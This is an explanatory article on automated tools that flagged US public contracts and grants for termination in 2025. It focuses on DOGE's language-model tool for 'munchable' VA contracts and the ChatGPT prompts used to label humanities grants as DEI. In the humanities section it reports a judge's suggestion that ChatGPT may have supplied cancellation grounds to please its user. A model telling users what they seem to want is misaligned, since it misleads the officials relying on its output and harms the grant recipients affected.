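# Automated Tools That Flag Public Programs, Grants, Contracts and Benefits for Termination

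## How public spending is normally ended, and where automated tools enter

Automated termination tools are computer programs that help governments choose which public commitments to end. Termination means ending a commitment before it would otherwise have run out. The commitment may be a research grant, a contract for hospital laundry or one person's disability payment. Most of these programs only go through a long list and mark, or flag, each item that seems to fit some rule. Triage is the overall sorting of commitments into those to keep, those to end and those that somebody should examine further.

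Governments in Australia, the Netherlands, Britain and several American states built automated flagging tools mainly to check payments to individuals. In 2025 the United States federal government began using similar tools on its own contracts and grants, during a wider drive that ended or changed thousands of them. The actions a government can lawfully take in response to a flag depend on the type of spending commitment.

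### What governments commit, and who may end it

An appropriation is a law in which Congress lets an agency spend up to a set sum on a stated purpose. Only Congress can cancel one. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, the President may ask Congress to do so and hold the money back for 45 days of its session while Congress considers the request. If Congress does not agree, the agency has to release the money. *Reforming the Federal Contracts and Grants System*, a trade news page from PubKGroup, reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found that the Trump administration breached the act more than once.

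Agencies spend much of the money through grants and contracts. A grant pays somebody outside the federal government, such as a state or a university, to pursue a public purpose. A contract buys goods or services for the government itself. In fiscal year 2025, agencies committed about $1.24 trillion to grants and $793 billion to contracts, according to GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026).

Contracts are the easiest to end. The government can stop one "for convenience", even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. A contracting officer, the official with authority to bind the government, sends written notice of the termination date and whether it covers all or part of the work. The contractor then generally has a year to claim a settlement, which can cover costs already incurred and a reasonable profit on the work done, so ending a contract often costs the government money. The agency may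 also still need the work. GAO describes an agency that cut more than $28 million from a contract for modernizing its financial management, then gave the same contractor a new one for $27.4 million to finish the same work.

An agency can end a grant only on grounds found in the law that authorized it or in the agreement with the recipient. GAO lists the usual grounds: the recipient broke the terms, both sides agree to stop, the recipient asks to end the award, or the award no longer serves the agency's priorities. The last ground can be read broadly, but the law behind a particular program may leave less room for it. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, Judge McMahon, a federal judge in New York, read the humanities statute as allowing penalties after an award only for the recipient's own failures, and as leaving that judgment to the endowment's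 chairperson.

A statute sets out who qualifies for an individual benefit, such as a pension or unemployment pay. An official can stop paying a person who no longer meets the conditions, normally after explaining why and offering a hearing, but cannot stop because priorities have changed. Ending the benefit for everyone takes a new law. In parliamentary systems, the cabinet usually commands a majority in the legislature, so it can end a program by changing the budget or the law with much less resistance. Its officials must still follow the statute when they stop one person's benefit.

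A tool can therefore produce a correct answer and still point to an unlawful termination. For example, a grant may not match a new president's priorities, but the law may not allow the government to end it for that reason.

### DOGE and the orders of 2025

The Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, was behind most of the American reviews. President Trump created it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, with Executive Order 14158, published in the Federal Register as *Establishing and Implementing the President’s “Department of Government Efficiency”* (2025). DOGE was never legally a department. The order renamed the US Digital Service, a White House technology unit dating from 2014, as the US DOGE Service and set up a temporary organization inside it that would expire on 4 July 2026.

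Each agency head also had to form a DOGE team of at least four people, typically a leader, an engineer, a human resources specialist and an attorney, with no place reserved for a contracting officer or grants specialist. The team leader advised the agency head, who kept the legal powers of the post. Agencies had to give the DOGE Service "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records", so an engineer could see the records of thousands of awards without belonging to the office that managed them. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) identified 206 DOGE personnel who held posts in the Executive Office of the President between January 2025 and January 2026, excluding people who worked only inside agencies.

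In two other orders signed the same day, Trump told agencies to cut spending on particular subjects. Order 14151 directed them to end, as far as the law allowed, programs and grants for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and for environmental justice, as well as "equity-related" contracts. GAO's *DHS 2025 Contract Terminations* points out that the order did not define "equity-related". Order 14168 directed agencies to stop funding "gender ideology" and included a definition of the term.

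Order 14222, of 26 February 2025, was much broader because it covered spending on any subject. *Implementing the President’s “Department of Government Efficiency” Cost Efficiency Initiative* (2025), as it is titled in the Federal Register, required every agency head to review all existing contracts and grants within its scope, in consultation with the DOGE team leader. Agency heads then had to end or modify them, "where appropriate and consistent with applicable law", to reduce spending or redirect it toward efficiency and the administration's policies. The order exempted law enforcement, immigration enforcement, the military and some other fields. It also exempted "direct assistance to individuals", so the tools that cut off people's benefits have other origins.

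DOGE faded before its expiry date. Scott Kupor, who heads the Office of Personnel Management, the government's personnel agency, said of DOGE, "That doesn't exist" (Reuters, *Exclusive-DOGE 'doesn't exist' with eight months left on its charter*, 2025). His office had by then taken over many of its functions (Fortune, 2025), though he also wrote that its principles "remain alive and well" (Washington Technology, *DOGE no longer has ‘centralized leadership’ under White House tech team*, 2025). The temporary organization expired on schedule in July 2026, claiming $215 billion in savings. *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline* (Mion, 2026) compared that total with DOGE's much larger original goals. About $110 billion of the claimed savings came from contracts, grants and leases, and GAO found some of the estimates wrong or unsupported. The wider DOGE Service has no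 expiry date, and GAO thinks its staff and people in the agencies may continue some of the work.

### Thirty days

Order 14222 gave agency heads 30 days, until 28 March 2025, to complete the review. The order does not mention artificial intelligence, but the deadline probably did more to bring in software than an instruction to use it would have.

Sahil Lavingia, the DOGE engineer who built the tool for the Department of Veterans Affairs, told the investigative newsroom ProPublica that doing this by hand was "not possible" because "you have 90,000 contracts", and that even with code "it's not really possible". The department's own figure was 76,000 contracts.

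The claim looks too strong, at least for the whole department. The period held 22 working days, so a reviewer who spent ten minutes on each contract would get through about 1,050. At that pace, reviewing all 76,000 contracts would take about 72 people. At an hour each, it would take about 430, and the department employed nearly half a million. Ten minutes is not long enough to understand a complicated contract, and people who can read one properly are scarce, but the department had enough people to attempt a review that was out of reach for a handful of newcomers.

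The Department of Homeland Security reviewed its contracts under the same order as the veterans' department. In March 2025 its component agencies sorted more than 17,000 contracts into three groups ("mission critical", "mission essential" and "other") and recommended what to do with them. The people who ran the contracts did the sorting, and GAO's account of the review mentions no AI. The task was easier than the veterans' department's because there were fewer than a quarter as many contracts, and any contract for immigration or law enforcement went into the top category more or less automatically.

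Terminations were rushed across the government. By April 2025, DOGE had reported 92 percent of the grant terminations it would ever list and 65 percent of the contract terminations, according to GAO.

### From a rule to a stopped payment

In a hypothetical case, an agency wants to end "equity-related" grants, and a university holds a grant to test rural wells for arsenic. Someone first has to turn the policy into a *criterion*, a yes-or-no question that a tool can answer. The university's application may run to forty pages, but the tool's *input data* are only the two sentences about it in the agency's spreadsheet, one of which mentions "underserved counties". From those two sentences, the tool produces a *classification* of the grant as equity-related, and the grant goes onto a *list* with several hundred others.

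Next an official makes the *human decision*, which may mean reading the application, calling the program office, or quickly approving the whole list. If the grant stays on the list, the university receives a *notice* or finds that a *payment has stopped*. The agency keeps a *record*, which may cover the whole process or only include the letter. The last stage is the *appeal*, to the agency or to a court, where the university will want to know why its arsenic grant was treated as an equity matter.

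Mistakes near the start of this chain carry through to later steps unless somebody catches them. The official who has the list can review a wrongly flagged grant, but can't easily notice one that met the criterion and was missed, because it isn't on the list.

Spending listed for termination is not always ended. DOGE selected for termination a contract for computer support at more than 700 military medical facilities. After defense officials explained the work, DOGE agreed to leave the contract alone, and it continued unchanged, but GAO found that DOGE's website still claimed $1.7 billion in savings from it. DOGE also listed 679 leases as terminated in March 2025, then later removed 415 of them because the government was no longer considering ending them.

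Payments can also stop without any decision to terminate, which leaves a contractor waiting for the money with no termination to appeal. Order 14222 required agencies to build a system in which an employee wrote a short justification for each payment, and the agency head could pause any payment that lacked one. According to GAO, Homeland Security went further in the spring of 2025 and briefly paused payments on all the contracts and grants under review, with some exemptions, while it built the software.

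### Four kinds of tool

The classification step is where the software does its work, and four kinds of tool turn up there.

Keyword search is the simplest method. The program looks for fixed strings of letters, so a search for "tribal" or "equality" returns every description containing the word, regardless of context. McMahon records that both words were on the keyword lists used, along with a chatbot, to sort humanities grants in 2025. Anyone with the word list can repeat the search and get the same result.

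Data matching compares records from two or more databases to find people or payments that appear not to fit the rules. For example, a pension office might check its roll against the register of deaths. Data matching produces errors when similar records belong to different people or cover different periods.

A scoring formula adds up points for recorded features of each case and ranks the cases by their totals. A benefits office might score every claim by how likely it is to contain an error and send the top thousand to investigators. Somebody has to choose the features, the points for each, and the cut-off.

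A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is an AI system trained on text to respond in writing to written instructions. An official gives it a document and an instruction, called a prompt. ProPublica reported, for instance, that the language model used to sort veterans' department contracts had instructions to spare only work "directly supporting patient care". Unlike a keyword search, a model can identify a relevant contract that uses none of the expected words. However, nobody can tell from the prompt alone exactly which contracts the model will flag, especially if the prompt leaves its main term undefined.

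### The case for automating

Supporters argue that no official can read everything when about $2 trillion goes out each year in contracts and grants, and that old commitments continue by default if an agency reads none of them. Pete Kasperowicz, press secretary at the Department of Veterans Affairs, told ProPublica that, as far as the department knew, nobody had done a review like this before, and called it a "commonsense precedent". Supporters see the software as only a way to choose what people look at first.

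Speed matters to the recipients too. When agencies reviewed awards under the infrastructure and climate laws of the Biden years, GAO found more than 2,500 of them, worth $33.6 billion, still waiting for a decision, and recipients worried about what the delay was doing to their projects. A faster sort would have told them sooner where they stood. (Trump had ordered the pause that kept them waiting, so the example does not flatter the reviewers.)

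One argument for automated tools is that they can apply the same test to every award, whereas forty program officers would each draw the line in a different place. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on Order 14222 promised "modern technology" and "rigorous standards" in the same sentence. The consistency argument is strong when the standard is clear. When the standard is a phrase like "equity-related", a tool can apply it 10,000 times without anyone having decided what it means.

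Another argument for these tools is that they give elected leaders control, which seems to have mattered most to the people doing the work. Trump said Order 14222 was meant to make spending transparent and government employees accountable to the public. Nate Cavanaugh, who led DOGE's work on small agencies, said in testimony that McMahon quotes that DOGE moved quickly "to avoid Government employees dragging their feet on cancellations". The reasoning is that voters chose a president who promised cuts, and permanent staff tend to defend the programs they run, so the president needs a way to find cuts without relying on them.

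It is a serious argument, but voters also elect Congress, which wrote the appropriations and the statutes behind them. The argument is strongest for contracts, where the law lets the executive stop buying something because its needs have changed. It is weaker for grants whose statutes name the grounds for ending them. It hardly applies to benefits, because the legislature has already specified who gets paid.

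## The language model that sorted veterans' department contracts

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and nearly 1,200 clinics, and at the start of 2025 it held contracts worth about $67 billion. DOGE wanted to cut a tenth of that. The search for cuts began weeks before Sahil Lavingia wrote his tool, and the first attempt went badly.

Fahrenthold, Nehamas and Singer-Vine report in *Facing painful cuts, the VA reported dubious savings to DOGE* that DOGE staff picked out more than 870 contracts that looked unnecessary, concentrating on ones categorized as "consulting" or "research". VA employees objected to many of the choices, but the department's leaders went ahead. On 25 February Doug Collins, the secretary of veterans affairs, announced on social media nearly $2 billion in cancellations. Within two hours the acting head of VA health care had emailed colleagues about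 more than 100 cuts that could damage clinical trials, cancer care and suicide prevention. The next morning a contracting official ordered a halt to every termination in progress. In early March the department settled on a shorter list of 585 contracts, which it valued at about $1.8 billion in *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts* (2025).

Lavingia arrived on 17 March. He had nearly 15 years' experience as a software engineer and had founded Gumroad, a small e-commerce company, but he had never worked in government or health care and had no formal training in AI. He told ProPublica that he finished a first version of the tool on his second day, using AI to help write the code, and spent his first week downloading contracts to his laptop and analyzing them. He called contracts the department could do without "munchable".

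### What the model received

The tool sent each contract to a language model twice, once to extract basic facts and once to decide whether the contract was "munchable." Lavingia posted the code online in late March with the approval of Elon Musk, who then ran DOGE. ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* also includes the main prompts, with comments from outside experts.

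On both passes, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of the document. ProPublica estimates this at about 2,500 words, but 1,700 is probably closer, since ordinary English averages about six characters a word, including the space. Either figure amounts to the first few pages, which in these contracts contained little more than summary information. The model did not receive anything later in the document, such as a detailed description of the work.

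A comment in the code gives "token limits" as the reason for the cut. Tokens are the fragments of words used to measure text for language models. This reason puzzled the experts, because OpenAI had models that could take more than 50 times as much text. Lavingia said he had to use an older model because the VA already had a contract for it. ProPublica identifies the models he used only as outdated, inexpensive, general-purpose ones from OpenAI.

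The first pass was meant to extract ten items, including the contract number, the vendor, a short description and the total value. The dollar values were the least accurate. The model listed about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Those entries would add up to more than $37 billion, over half the value of all the VA's contracts. Anyone who sorted the column would have seen the same figure repeated for pages.

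ProPublica traced some of the wrong values to outdated versions of a contract and others to an unrelated number on the page. USAspending, a public database of federal awards, already lists the amounts, so finding them didn't require a language model. Lavingia agreed that his method had caused errors and said VA staff later corrected them.

### What counted as munchable

Lavingia began both passes with the same system prompt, a standing instruction meant to shape everything the model does. The prompt included instructions on what to cut, which were irrelevant to the first pass because the model only had to copy out facts. Experts told ProPublica that irrelevant instructions can make a model's answers worse.

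The prompt for the second pass sorted contracts by their distance from a patient. Level 0 was "direct patient care", with a bedside nurse as the example, and level 1 was "necessary consultants that can't be insourced", meaning consultants whose work department employees could not take over. The model was to spare both. Contracts at level 2 or above, "multiple layers removed from veterans care", were munchable, and so was any service that employees could easily perform. These last two rules decided most classifications. Nearly every justification the model produced mentioned direct patient care in some form, and about a third included the claim that the VA could do the work in-house.

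The prompt left several terms undefined. The model was to consider terminating standing agreements, under which the VA orders goods or services as it needs them, if the work was "not core medical/benefits", but the prompt did not define "core". It also classed DEI contracts as munchable without defining DEI. This had little effect, because the model flagged very few contracts as DEI. Procurement experts told ProPublica that information about DEI is unlikely to appear in the opening pages of a contract. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, pointed to a line telling the model to "distinguish" clinical from psychosocial support. The line did not specify which of the two to keep.

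Elsewhere Lavingia gave very specific instructions, but they conflicted. He listed "healthcare technology management" as munchable and, a few lines later, "maintenance of critical medical equipment" as work to spare, although the first is the usual name for the second in hospitals. He also made support for the PACT Act munchable, although the department must by law carry out that 2022 act, which extended care and benefits to veterans exposed to toxic substances. He exempted seventeen kinds of audit and inspection, but the model still flagged many audit and compliance contracts as "soft services", a label he had supplied in the system prompt for administrative work.

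For maintenance contracts, the model also had to consider "whether pricing appears reasonable" and flag any that seemed too expensive, even if the work was necessary. It had no price list or comparable contracts, and it received only the first few pages of each contract. Waldo Jaquith, who oversaw technology contracting at the Treasury Department under President Obama, said judging prices was hard even for a human and that he saw no way a language model could do it without a lot of specialized training.

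In a later addition to the prompt, under a heading about "past analysis errors", Lavingia told the model that three more kinds of work were munchable, including the management of drugs over their life cycle and backup administrative roles. He thought the passage probably dated from a session in which a DOGE colleague complained that an earlier version was "not being aggressive enough". ProPublica found no correction for a contract that the model had wrongly flagged, which suggests that whoever was checking the output was looking for missed cuts.

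The prompt listed call centers, training, recruiting and basic computer support, among other things, as easy to bring in-house, and the model flagged more than 500 contracts on that ground. Better wording would not have fixed this rule, because the VA had a hiring freeze and was then planning to cut about 80,000 employees. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania who studies government use of AI, said that such services are often cheaper to buy, and that bringing them in-house could draw staff away from patients. Lavingia conceded that some of the jobs might be better left to contractors.

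### Internet service and ceiling lifts

The model flagged several contracts for internet service at VA offices. The reason it generated for one was that connectivity is an infrastructure service "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care" and that the department could probably provide it in-house.

The first half of that follows from the instructions, because an office internet connection isn't bedside care, which put it at level 2 or above. The system prompt protected health care computing "directly supporting patient care", but a bandwidth contract is unlikely to mention patients in its opening pages. The second half is wrong, since a hospital system can't easily become its own internet provider, although the prompt listed basic computer support as easy to insource. The model made one poor guess but otherwise followed a rule that would also make a hospital's electricity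 contract "munchable". A more capable model given the same rule might well have flagged the same contracts.

The model failed differently with a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, the overhead hoists that staff use to move patients. On the first pass, it filled in every field as "not found". On the second, it cited a lack of evidence of clinical work, treated the contract as administrative support, and marked it "munchable". The contract described the lifts as "critical safety devices for employees and patients", and maintenance of critical medical equipment was on the list of things to spare. The published prompt let the model write "not found" for a missing fact but gave it no similar option when it had too little information for a verdict.

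Nobody has published an error rate for the tool. ProPublica examined the code and the contracts the tool had flagged, which is enough to show that some flags were wrong and why, but not how common the errors were. ProPublica also did not report how many contracts the tool processed, so the share it flagged is unknown.

### From the list to a decision

Lavingia says he gave VA employees a list of the contracts with the munchable ones at the top. He told ProPublica that no contract ended "without human review" and said, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says."

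In its defense, the department also points to the human reviews that came after the software. Kasperowicz, the press secretary, told ProPublica that decisions followed "careful and methodical multilevel reviews" by senior leaders, contracting officials and the career experts responsible for each contract. He had also said that the VA would not cancel services to veterans, or work it could not do itself, without a contingency plan.

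Most of what is known about those reviews comes from February, before the tool existed, and it does not fit that description well. One employee recalled having only a few hours to justify keeping a service. An internal email limited the justification to one sentence of at most 255 characters, or about 40 words, explaining why the contract was essential to the department's statutory purposes.

The VA's inspector general, its internal watchdog, later documented the worst of the deadlines. On 21 February, officials received 1,049 contract actions (which can be whole contracts or single orders under them), according to Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026). They had less than 11 hours to review them all, get approval from deputy under secretaries and report back. Some offices did not finish. The director of one told the inspector general that senior advisers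 and DOGE representatives ordered the terminations to proceed anyway.

Reviewers did have a questionnaire, which asked whether a contract provided direct care to veterans, needed specialized skills that the VA could not hire, or provided only administrative support. Those categories nearly match the levels in Lavingia's prompt, so he may have automated a crude test that the department was already using in a hurry.

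By the time Lavingia had a list to hand over, the department was more willing to refuse. Fahrenthold and colleagues write that after the February reversal, VA leaders treated DOGE's targets "less as an order and more as a menu" and often chose smaller items such as training classes and inspections. Lavingia told them that he identified more than 4,000 potential new cuts, that nobody seemed to listen, and that "the power had shifted back" by the time he got there.

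ProPublica's count of flagged contracts is lower, at just over 2,000. The two figures may come from different runs, since GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* quotes one of the reporters describing the leaked output as results from "the first attempts" to run the code. There is little evidence for the article's claim that AI had a "prominent role" in choosing what the VA cut. By June 2025 ProPublica had confirmed that at least two dozen contracts on the list had been canceled. One was for maintaining a gene-sequencing machine that researchers used to develop cancer treatments, another paid Columbia University to analyze blood samples for a VA study, and others helped the department recruit nurses and assess their work.

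Two dozen is a minimum, because the department would not release a full list. It is also unclear how many of the cancellations the tool caused, since DOGE staff had searched research and consulting contracts without it in February. Lavingia has some interest in saying that nobody listened to him, but his account fits the order of events. Before Lavingia had written any code, DOGE staff and VA leaders chose the February cuts, which the department had to reverse overnight.

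### Which cancellations held, and what they saved

Congress struggled to find out what the VA had canceled. In a letter published by the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee (2025), Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King said a list the department sent in May was riddled with errors. Using federal databases, the committee's minority staff counted more than 650 terminations for convenience between 20 January and 30 May. They judged that most of the canceled contracts were for services to veterans or for critical operations, such as boiler maintenance and nursing home care. The senators asked the inspector general to investigate and establish what instructions Lavingia had received, who had approved his code, and which of the contracts he identified had since ended.

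The inspector general reported in September 2026 that, of 2,210 contract actions under review, the VA had terminated 435, worth about $1.1 billion. The other 1,775 were either reinstated or never terminated for convenience (Mordowanec, *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*, 2026). The department had initially reported a total of $120.9 billion (Oliverio, *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*, 2026).

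One contract action accounted for more than $21 billion of the error; its real value was about $74 million. Bureaucracy Times attributes the inflated values to a tracking dashboard that miscalculated them and to officials who did not know contracting terms. The language model made a very similar but far smaller mistake with the contracts it valued at $34 million.

The count of terminations was inflated too. In July 2025 the VA told Congress it had terminated or was terminating 1,667 contracts. The inspector general found 366 terminations, 17 of which the department later reversed by reinstating the contracts. Most of the rest were orders that had reached their normal end, including ones for prosthetics, surgical implants and wheelchair ramps. An official said that DOGE representatives "wanted to claim credit for any contracts that ended". Fahrenthold and colleagues looked into one termination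 that involved the contract of a deceased 85-year-old hospital chaplain in Denver.

The $1.1 billion is the value of the contracts, not the amount saved. When the VA announced $1.8 billion of cancellations in March 2025, it expected to recover only about $900 million, because it had already spent the rest. At the same ratio, it would recover about $550 million of the $1.1 billion, before subtracting the cost of replacing any work it still needed. Settlements cost little by comparison. Of the 267 that the inspector general examined, 150 cost nothing and the other 117 cost about $10.6 million in total. GAO has not tested the VA's figures in detail, because its sample of DOGE-listed contracts came from the Defense Department, the health department and the foreign aid agency.

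*VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* (Heckman, 2026) reports that contracting officers generally followed the rules for ending a contract, which shows that a termination can be procedurally correct even when the reasons for choosing it are poor. Opinions differ on the harm. Benjamin Ambrose worked under one of the canceled contracts, fixing faults between VA computer systems that kept veterans from their benefits. He told senators that nobody was left to do that work. Kasperowicz maintained that the terminations would not affect care or benefits. Randy Reese of Disabled American Veterans, an advocacy group, said in July 2025 that he was satisfied with how the department had so far avoided damaging changes.

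The senators' questions about the AI tool are harder to answer. Bureaucracy Times' account of the inspector general's findings covers deadlines, faulty lists and dollar values, but does not mention Lavingia's code. DOGE dismissed Lavingia in May 2025, after he talked to a magazine about his work. VA officials declined to tell ProPublica whether they would keep using his tool.

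## The keyword lists and chatbot that sorted humanities grants

The humanities grants that DOGE ended in April 2025 are much better documented than the veterans' contracts because the people who lost the money sued. Their lawyers obtained the prompts, the spreadsheets and sworn testimony from the two DOGE staff members who ran the review.

Congress founded the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) in 1965 to fund work in history, literature, philosophy and related fields. Its grants go to universities, museums, archives, filmmakers and individual writers. At the start of April 2025, more than 1,400 recipients got notices terminating grants worth over $100 million. Judge McMahon ruled in May 2026 that the terminations violated the Constitution and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them.

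Most of the detail comes from court exhibits posted online by one of the plaintiffs, the American Historical Association (2026), including the deposition of Justin Fox, who did most of the sorting. The plaintiffs chose which evidence to submit, but the government admitted many of the central facts about how Fox used ChatGPT.

### How the endowment normally chooses

A panel of experts first reviews an application to NEH, and then NEH staff make a recommendation. The National Council on the Humanities, made up of the chairperson and 26 private citizens, reviews the application next. The chairperson makes the final decision, but by law must generally wait for the council's recommendation. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official who later became acting chairman, testified that chairs follow it more than 90 percent of the time because they trust the peer review.

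Termination was very rare. Wolfson could recall only "a couple" of cases in roughly two decades at the agency, and those involved recipients who had not complied with their grant terms.

Several groups of people had already judged every grant that DOGE reviewed. Nate Cavanaugh, Fox's team leader, testified that he and Fox looked at each grant's size, how much money was left and its description in a spreadsheet. They did not open the applications or look at project websites. Neither had worked in government before or had any background in the humanities.

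### Low, medium, high and not applicable

NEH employees did the first round of sorting before DOGE arrived. Brett Bobley, the agency's chief information officer, told staff to rate how far each grant made since the start of 2021 promoted DEI, environmental justice or "gender ideology". The ratings were high, medium, low and "N/A" (not applicable). Michael McDonald, then the acting chairman, testified that the purpose was to identify grants for potential termination.

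The staff ratings were fairly crude too. According to the American Historical Association's *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026), staff rated a book about Black and Indigenous farmers in the Midwest "high" partly because it discussed racial discrimination. They rated the association's grant "high" for environmental justice because it "violated the administration's views" on climate change. The staff seem to have rated many grants by subject, but a history of discrimination does not necessarily promote anything.

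Still, they put 1,162 grants in the N/A group, about three-quarters of the total. On 13 March 2025 Wolfson sent the ratings to DOGE, and Fox began looking for reasons to move grants out of that group.

### Detection Codes

Fox had already made his own list. Before he and Cavanaugh first met the NEH leadership on 12 March, he downloaded the agency's active grants from a public government website and searched the descriptions for about 55 words and phrases, which he called "Detection Codes". They included "immigrant", "refugees", "solidarity", "citizenship", "melting pot" and "homosexual", but not "heterosexual" or "white". When a lawyer asked why "immigrant" was there, Fox answered that it could indicate DEI.

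He sorted the results under two headings, "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The spreadsheet, which the American Historical Association (2026) also published, has a column for the word that triggered each match. A new storage building for the Shaker Museum in New York state counted as one of the "Craziest Grants" because its description mentioned the Shakers' "social legacy of communalism, inclusion, and pacifism". A walking tour about affordable housing in San Francisco also matched "inclusion" because its description contained "inclusionary housing", a planning term for developments that set aside some cheaper homes.

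*Poetry in America*, a public television series, matched "diversity". Its description included the phrase "the richness and diversity of american culture", which closely resembles the wording of the law that created the endowment. Congress authorized NEH to support work reflecting "the diversity and richness of our American cultural heritage" and specifically mentioned the cultures of minority, rural, tribal and inner-city communities. Applicants have good reason to echo the statute when they apply, so a search for "diversity" or "tribal" will tend to pick out grants that fit the law well.

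The keyword list's influence is unclear. Fox testified that it "got thrown out" after the first meeting, when NEH offered its own more current data, and that he never showed it to McDonald or Wolfson. But McMahon counts keyword searches among the methods DOGE used to select grants. Fox emailed the spreadsheet to himself on 3 April, under the subject line "Crazy grants", and could not remember why. The list probably did more to establish what he was looking for than to determine which grants were terminated, since the next stage started from a different spreadsheet and covered many more projects.

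### "Does the following relate at all to DEI?"

For each of the 1,162 grants that staff had rated N/A, Fox gave ChatGPT that question and the grant's description. The rest of the prompt asked for a factual answer of less than 120 characters, or about 20 words, starting with "Yes." or "No." and then a brief explanation. It also told the model not to use the phrases "this initiative" or "this description", presumably because Fox wanted sentences that would make sense on their own in a spreadsheet column.

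The prompt did not define DEI. Fox testified that he did not know how the model interpreted the term and had not needed to teach it the meaning, because he was making the decision himself. On a different sheet, he had tried a prompt that asked ChatGPT to answer "from the perspective of someone looking to identify DEI grants", which comes close to telling the model which answer the user wants.

"Relate at all" is a very broad test, because almost any humanities project relates in some way to a culture or a group of people. Order 14151 had directed agencies to list recipients funded "to provide or advance" DEI programs, services or activities, which would cover a diversity training course but not obviously a history book. Fox could at least have put the order's wording in the prompt so that the model was given the right question.

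The format made things worse because the answer had to begin with "Yes." or "No." A language model produces text from left to right, so unless it works through the problem beforehand, the verdict is fixed before it has produced any reasons. The explanation then has to fit that verdict, and the whole answer is limited to 120 characters.

McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated requests that Fox wanted grounds for cancellation, and supplied them to please him. That is possible, but the wording of the question is enough to explain most of the bad answers, and ChatGPT also answered "No" several hundred times.

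### Plastics, a Dutch house and the Boston Pops

One of the projects, "How the City Became Plastic", was a history of how the plastics industry persuaded American cities to rewrite their building codes and waste programs between 1950 and 1980. ChatGPT answered that the description "highlights how the plastics industry influenced municipal government officials to favor plastics", added a clause about waste and infrastructure codes, and ended with "#DEI". The answer summarized the project accurately but gave no reason for the label. It also did not follow two of the prompt's instructions, since it ran to about 170 characters and used the phrase "this description". Anyone checking the output could have caught these faults without knowing anything about plastics.

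The Historic Albany Foundation had a grant to restore the Van Ostrande-Radliff House, which dates from the Dutch colonial period and is the oldest building in Albany, New York. According to ChatGPT, the work related to DEI by "preserving and celebrating the historic architecture and culture" of that period. This output did include a reason, that the project celebrated a culture, but nearly everything NEH funds does that, and the Dutch colonists were the people in charge in Albany.

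The Boston Symphony Orchestra wanted to digitize deteriorating tapes of Boston Pops radio concerts from 1958 to 1979. ChatGPT's output stated that preserving historical recordings and making them accessible promotes diversity, equity and inclusion "by sharing valuable cultural heritage". This reasoning treats access as a form of inclusion, so it would also classify every library and archive in the country as a DEI program.

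The same step recurs in a list of rationales that the American Historical Association (2026) published. In one, digitizing the papers of Thomas Gage, the British general who commanded in North America before the Revolution, counted as "promoting inclusivity and diversity in historical research". In another, a project to clean and rehouse objects at the Roswell Museum in New Mexico after a flood counted as related to DEI because the grant would support an intern.

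ChatGPT was inconsistent about this. The High Point Museum in North Carolina had a $349,000 grant to replace its heating and cooling system, and ChatGPT flagged the project because better equipment would help provide "greater access to diverse audiences". Fox submitted 11 grants for that kind of equipment, and ChatGPT flagged only two (Rogelberg, 2026, *DOGE cancelled a $349,000 grant to replace a museum’s HVAC*). The museum had already started work, and its director said it recovered about 70 percent of the award through the grant's termination clause.

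ChatGPT also answered "Yes" for a documentary on the Colfax massacre of 1873, in which a white mob killed Black people in Louisiana, and for a film about Jewish women in Nazi slave labor camps. Fox defended both answers under oath. He said the first film was DEI because it focused on "a singular race", and he applied much the same reasoning to any project centered on one ethnicity, culture, gender or religion. That definition doesn't obviously cover the Boston Pops, but for these two films Fox's judgment matched ChatGPT's answers. A better model would not have helped them unless somebody had also given it a narrower definition.

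### The merged spreadsheet

Fox then combined the two sets of judgments into one list, with columns headed "Yes/No DEI?" and "DEI Rationale". For every grant that NEH staff had rated low, medium or high, he entered "Yes" and the rationale "NEH identified DEI involvement", so a grant that staff had thought barely relevant got the same entries as one they had thought central. For the N/A grants that ChatGPT had flagged, the rationale column held the model's explanation. The email containing this spreadsheet was sent on 17 March, five days after the first meeting, according to an index of the exhibits by the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026), another of the plaintiffs.

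The merged list had 1,057 grants marked "Yes", including grants that staff had rated and that Fox did not put through ChatGPT at this stage. Rogelberg writes that DOGE analyzed 1,163 grants with ChatGPT and that 1,057 of them were flagged, which would be 91 percent, but this counts the staff-rated grants as ChatGPT results. The 1,163 is also one too high, probably because it includes the header row, since the prompts fill rows 2 to 1,163 of Fox's sheet. McMahon's opinion is also imprecise about the 1,057. It gives the figure straight after discussing ChatGPT's answers and describes all 1,057 grants as identified "in this manner".

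The court papers do not give a separate total for ChatGPT, but other figures allow an estimate. DOGE listed about 1,477 grants to cancel and spared about 40, for a total of roughly 1,517. Subtracting the 1,162 rated N/A leaves about 355 that staff had linked to DEI or the other topics. If those account for 355 of the 1,057 flagged grants, ChatGPT flagged about 700, or 60 percent of what it received. The plaintiffs also say that neither staff nor ChatGPT flagged approximately 400 grants. Subtracting those from the 1,162 gives about 760, or 66 percent. Neither estimate is exact because the lists changed from week to week, but ChatGPT probably said "Yes" to around two-thirds of the descriptions.

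| Group of grants | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated N/A by NEH staff and sent to ChatGPT | 1,162 |
| Marked "Yes" for DEI in the merged list (staff ratings plus ChatGPT) | 1,057 |
| Flagged by ChatGPT alone (estimate) | 700 to 760 |
| Flagged by neither staff nor ChatGPT | about 400 |
| On DOGE's lists to cancel | about 1,477 |
| Spared | about 40 |

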